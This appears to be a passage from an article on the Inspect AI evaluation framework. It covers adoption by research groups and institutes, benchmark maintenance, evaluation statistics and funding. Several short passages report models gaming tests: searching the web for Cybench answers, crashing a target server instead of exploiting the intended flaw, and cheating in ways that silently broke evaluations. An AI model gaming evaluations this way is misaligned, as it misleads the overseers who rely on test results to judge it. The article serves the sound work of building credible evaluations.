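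Apollo Research wanted to make joint work easier as well as avoid duplicated effort. In earlier collaborations it had rewritten its evaluations for whichever framework the partner knew best, a process it called "quite painful". It also hoped that teams would learn more from each other if they used the same terms and could compare code.

Apollo worried mostly about giving up a tool that it controlled. It had built its harness for its own narrow needs, and a general framework might be more complicated and harder to debug. Outside maintainers might take longer to add features or have other priorities. Moving the existing evaluations could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo also disagreed with Inspect's design, which did not prioritise type safety as its own harness did. Type safety catches mistakes, such as passing text where a number belongs, before the program runs.

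Apollo then spent three months building evaluations on Inspect and running them at scale. It found various problems, but none it considered fundamental. Inspect covered everything Apollo was already doing and had features that Apollo's own harness lacked, such as web browsing tools. Apollo also became less worried about slow development, because Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

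The other concerns were less fully resolved. Apollo felt that the team took its objections seriously, but they were still discussing type safety when Apollo announced the switch. Migration also still required effort. Apollo expected the benefits to outweigh it, but gave no figures for time spent or saved.

In its June 2026 Playbook post, UK AISI reports that Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The post also quotes Apollo on "features which would take us months to build ourselves". These were features Apollo expected Inspect to gain, including secure sandboxes. UK AISI has since released a sandboxing toolkit, so Apollo got at least some of what it expected. Much of what persuaded Apollo was the quality of the people behind Inspect, but Apollo was a heavy early user whose needs overlapped with AISI's. A small group with unusual needs might not get the same attention.

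### METR, CAISI and the AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, also gave up its own harness, Vivaria, in favour of a framework that others were using. Unlike Apollo's harness, Vivaria was already open source. According to METR's *Vivaria* page, the organisation is moving its evaluations to Inspect, winding down work on new Vivaria features and recommending Inspect for new projects.

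By June 2026, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR's technical staff was calling Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. The quote comes from a promotional post by AISI, but METR's own software supports it. Hawk, METR's open-source platform, runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers. It sets up the isolated environments, manages the credentials for calling models, and collects the results in a database that researchers can browse. METR's old system, Vivaria, also had a results database and a web interface, so METR replaced the core of that system with Inspect but had to rebuild some of the tools around it.

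The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, says in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) that Inspect is the framework it uses to run evaluations. The two governments have also shared evaluations and worked together on research, the sort of collaboration Allaire said he wanted. Michael Schmatz, an AISI researcher, reported that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of computer security exercises, on the one in Inspect Evals. Staff from both organisations then worked on *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which uses the Inspect Evals version of Cybench as its running example.

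Adopting the shared tools hasn't made everyone's scores comparable. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it used Inspect's standard agent. CAISI warned that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-Bench, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent program and token budget.

The evidence is weaker for AI companies. The Decoder reported that Anthropic built Petri, its open-source tool for automated safety audits, on Inspect. According to IT Brief Australia, Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic therefore uses Inspect regularly for important work, but this doesn't show that it runs its other evaluations on Inspect. Husain wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind had also adopted Inspect. Inspect Evals includes 11 of DeepMind's self-reasoning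 tests, according to its *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* page, but a volunteer can port a company's published tests even if the company doesn't use Inspect.

### What the numbers count

UK AISI had accepted evaluations from over a dozen users when it announced Inspect Evals in November 2024. The collection held more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 90 by September. Inspect itself had more than 240 contributors by June 2026.

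The figure of over 200 ready-made evaluations probably counts tasks, and one benchmark can supply several, as DeepMind's 11 self-reasoning tests do. In May 2026, Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gave totals of more than 120 implementations and more than 200 tasks. Inspect's online catalogue can also confuse readers because UK AISI has separate entries for FeatureBench, a set of programming tasks, for its shorter version, and for copies of both that run on a particular company's cloud.

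Contributor counts don't reflect how much work each person did. Someone who corrects one line of documentation counts as much as the developer who asked on Manifund for about $15,000 to work on Inspect full time for a month. None of these totals show how often people run an evaluation or whether it gives correct results.

### Keeping 70 evaluations correct

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the Inspect Evals maintainers' first eight months. They organised volunteers into five-week groups, with one manager for five to ten engineers. A volunteer first wrote a plan for moving a published benchmark into Inspect, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Volunteers then wrote the code and checked each other's work in pairs. The maintainers also read logs by hand, because a broken tool can make a capable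 model look incapable.

As a final check, volunteers ran a leading model and compared its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5% called for an investigation. Such differences were fairly common because the original papers often left out their exact settings. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the questions or stopped at $100, which made the check rather imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 40 questions has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a perfectly faithful copy of the test could easily fail the check by chance, and a faulty one could pass.

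Abbas and colleagues also found common statistical habits in the field unsound, particularly relying on a single run. Repeating a test averages out some of the variation in a model's answers. To decide how many repeats, K, are worth paying for, they run 100 questions ten times each and look for a K that satisfies this condition:

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here σᵢ² is how much the model's score on question i varies between runs, averaged over the questions, and Var(x̄) is how much the average scores vary between questions. If the first is 0.06 and the second is 0.15, one run of a 200-question test gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and four runs give 2.9. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 2.7, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. After a few repeats, the money would be better spent on new questions.

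Their other recommendation is to compare models question by question. If one model gets 156 of 200 questions right and another gets 144, the difference is six points. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2.5 to 14.5 points, so the second model could still be better. But if their marks differ on only 20 questions, with the first model right on 16 of them, a paired analysis gives an interval from about 1.7 to 10.3 points, which favours the first model. This analysis requires both models' marks on each question, which Inspect's logs contain and published averages don't. That is one of the best practical arguments for a common log format.

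These procedures did not make users trust the collection. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact (2025), which then maintained it, collected detailed feedback from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Users were running their own quality checks because they doubted the implementations. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently because tools were badly configured or models had found ways to cheat. Updates to outside software could also change how an evaluation worked without anyone noticing. Arcadia was asking for money at the time and had a reason to stress the problems, but it was also unflattering to admit that users of a shared collection were duplicating each other's checks. In the same appeal, AISI researchers praised the collection, mostly for letting them run many tests quickly.

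Even a careful port can change what a score means. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* page warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original paper's, because the prompts and the way the model communicates with the test differ. By default, the benchmark counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, but a user who changes only the number of attempts gets the average across attempts instead. A model that succeeds on two of five attempts would then score 0.4 on that task instead of 1.

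On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations, having concluded that keeping everything in one package was "not sustainable". Authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Each evaluation installs separately, so updating one can't break another. Quality checks on these submissions are fairly minimal, and the old code standards have become optional advice, according to the project's *Technical Contribution Guide*. This is closer to the "long tail" that Allaire admired in R, with many authors and a central directory, but it loses some of the peer review he offered as a reason for a common collection.

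The old evaluations remain in the package. By November 2026, Generality Labs was accepting code changes only from people it had approved in advance and asking everyone else to report problems and include logs that demonstrate them.

### Open tools, private questions

If a developer's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can score well by remembering them. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of text from the web. Abbas and colleagues call this a persistent challenge and would like a trusted, central way to run private tests, because benchmark creators currently restrict access in different ways.

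Publishing a framework doesn't cause this problem, because an institute can still run secret questions on Inspect, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, they scored 44% and 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed much the same pattern as DeepSeek, with 73% and 41%, so DeepSeek's larger drop isn't strong evidence that it trained on public test material. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

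Agents can also find published answers during a test. CAISI found in its own logs that models had searched the internet for solutions to Cybench, and in at least 0.3% of the logs they succeeded by doing so. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but keeping questions private doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. On an internal CAISI benchmark about software vulnerabilities, models succeeded in at least 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

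Keeping questions private weakens Allaire's case, because outsiders can't find mistakes in an answer key they can't see. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous or easily contaminated material. Outsiders can then criticise a test's design, but they still have to take the individual questions on trust.

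### What evaluators still have to do

Two years after Inspect's release, AISI acknowledged that the framework was only one part of what an evaluation team needs. Its Engineering Playbook divides the work into five layers, and Inspect belongs to the first, "Evaluate". "Isolate" contains the agent safely, and "Connect" manages and records calls to model providers, including what they cost. "Run" gives researchers their machines, data and computing power, and "Scale" hosts the largest open-weight models.

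AISI says teams have often developed much of this supporting work from scratch, without documenting it. So Inspect has reduced duplication in writing and running tests, but a lot remained in the supporting work. The Playbook is meant to reduce this by offering guides, and open-source code where it exists. METR's Hawk meets some of the same needs, and because it is also open source, other teams can choose between using it and following AISI's approach.

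There are also more tools for reading logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists Inspect Scout, Docent and Apollo Revealer among the new ones and calls for standard log formats. Apollo gave up its own harness partly to avoid duplicated effort, but it has since put its name on a separate tool for the next stage, reading the logs.

Evaluators using shared tools must also decide for themselves what a test is for. In July 2026, government institutes completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce coding errors and make results easier to reproduce, but most of its advice concerns decisions that a framework leaves open. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, check that a benchmark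 measures it, and compare automatic marking with human judgement on a sample. It also advises them to read transcripts, especially of failures, and keep full logs with the model's version and provider.

The institutes say comparisons should use the same marking criteria for every model's answers, but the best prompt may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. Their guidance suggests splitting the questions into three sets so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the questions they report. Two to five questions are for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that might mean 4, 150 and 46. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. A model with 82% accuracy would have a standard error of nearly six points on the final 46 questions, about double the figure for all 200.

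The guidance does not cover agent tests in depth, but the institutes plan to address them next. Inspect's sandboxes and agent tools are most useful for these tests, whose settings are also the hardest to standardise.

### Living with Harbor

Inspect is one of several shared frameworks. The international guidance mentions both Inspect and Moonshot, which is from Singapore. Harbor, a framework for building and testing agents in isolated environments, has its own registry of benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, runs in Harbor.

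Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor* package connects the two frameworks by downloading tasks from Harbor's registry and running them in Inspect. The maintainers of Inspect Evals direct users to it for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, so nobody has to rewrite these benchmarks for Inspect. Sharing work this way takes less effort than persuading everyone to use one framework.

The connection carries over the tasks, but they may not run under the same conditions. Inspect Harbor uses a simple standard agent by default, while Terminal-Bench's sample command runs Claude Code. Someone who ran the same model on the same task in both places with these settings would be testing it inside two different agents.

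### Who pays for it now?

AISI and Meridian Labs develop Inspect together, but AISI's Playbook post doesn't describe how they divide the work or the cost. AISI uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations, which gives it a reason to keep supporting the framework. Users contribute too, including METR, whose engineers have worked on Inspect so that it can run larger tests.

AISI paid for the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the groups of volunteers. In 2025, as demand grew, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. It got enough for 1.2, because of AISI's budget and a new requirement to include value-added tax. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000. Arcadia raised the further $50,000 it sought from donors. One of them, Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, gave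 $10,000 and argued that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or even millions.

At RStudio, wider use of the free tools could bring in more paying customers. For Inspect Evals, wider use brought more bug reports and more code to review, while AISI paid for less staffing. Philanthropy filled the gap that time, but donors can withdraw funding as easily as governments can.

Meridian is a nonprofit, whereas RStudio became a public benefit corporation. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian so that the tool would be independent of any AI laboratory and others would see its results as neutral. Meridian therefore has to fund a growing set of tools without depending too heavily on the companies whose models those tools test.
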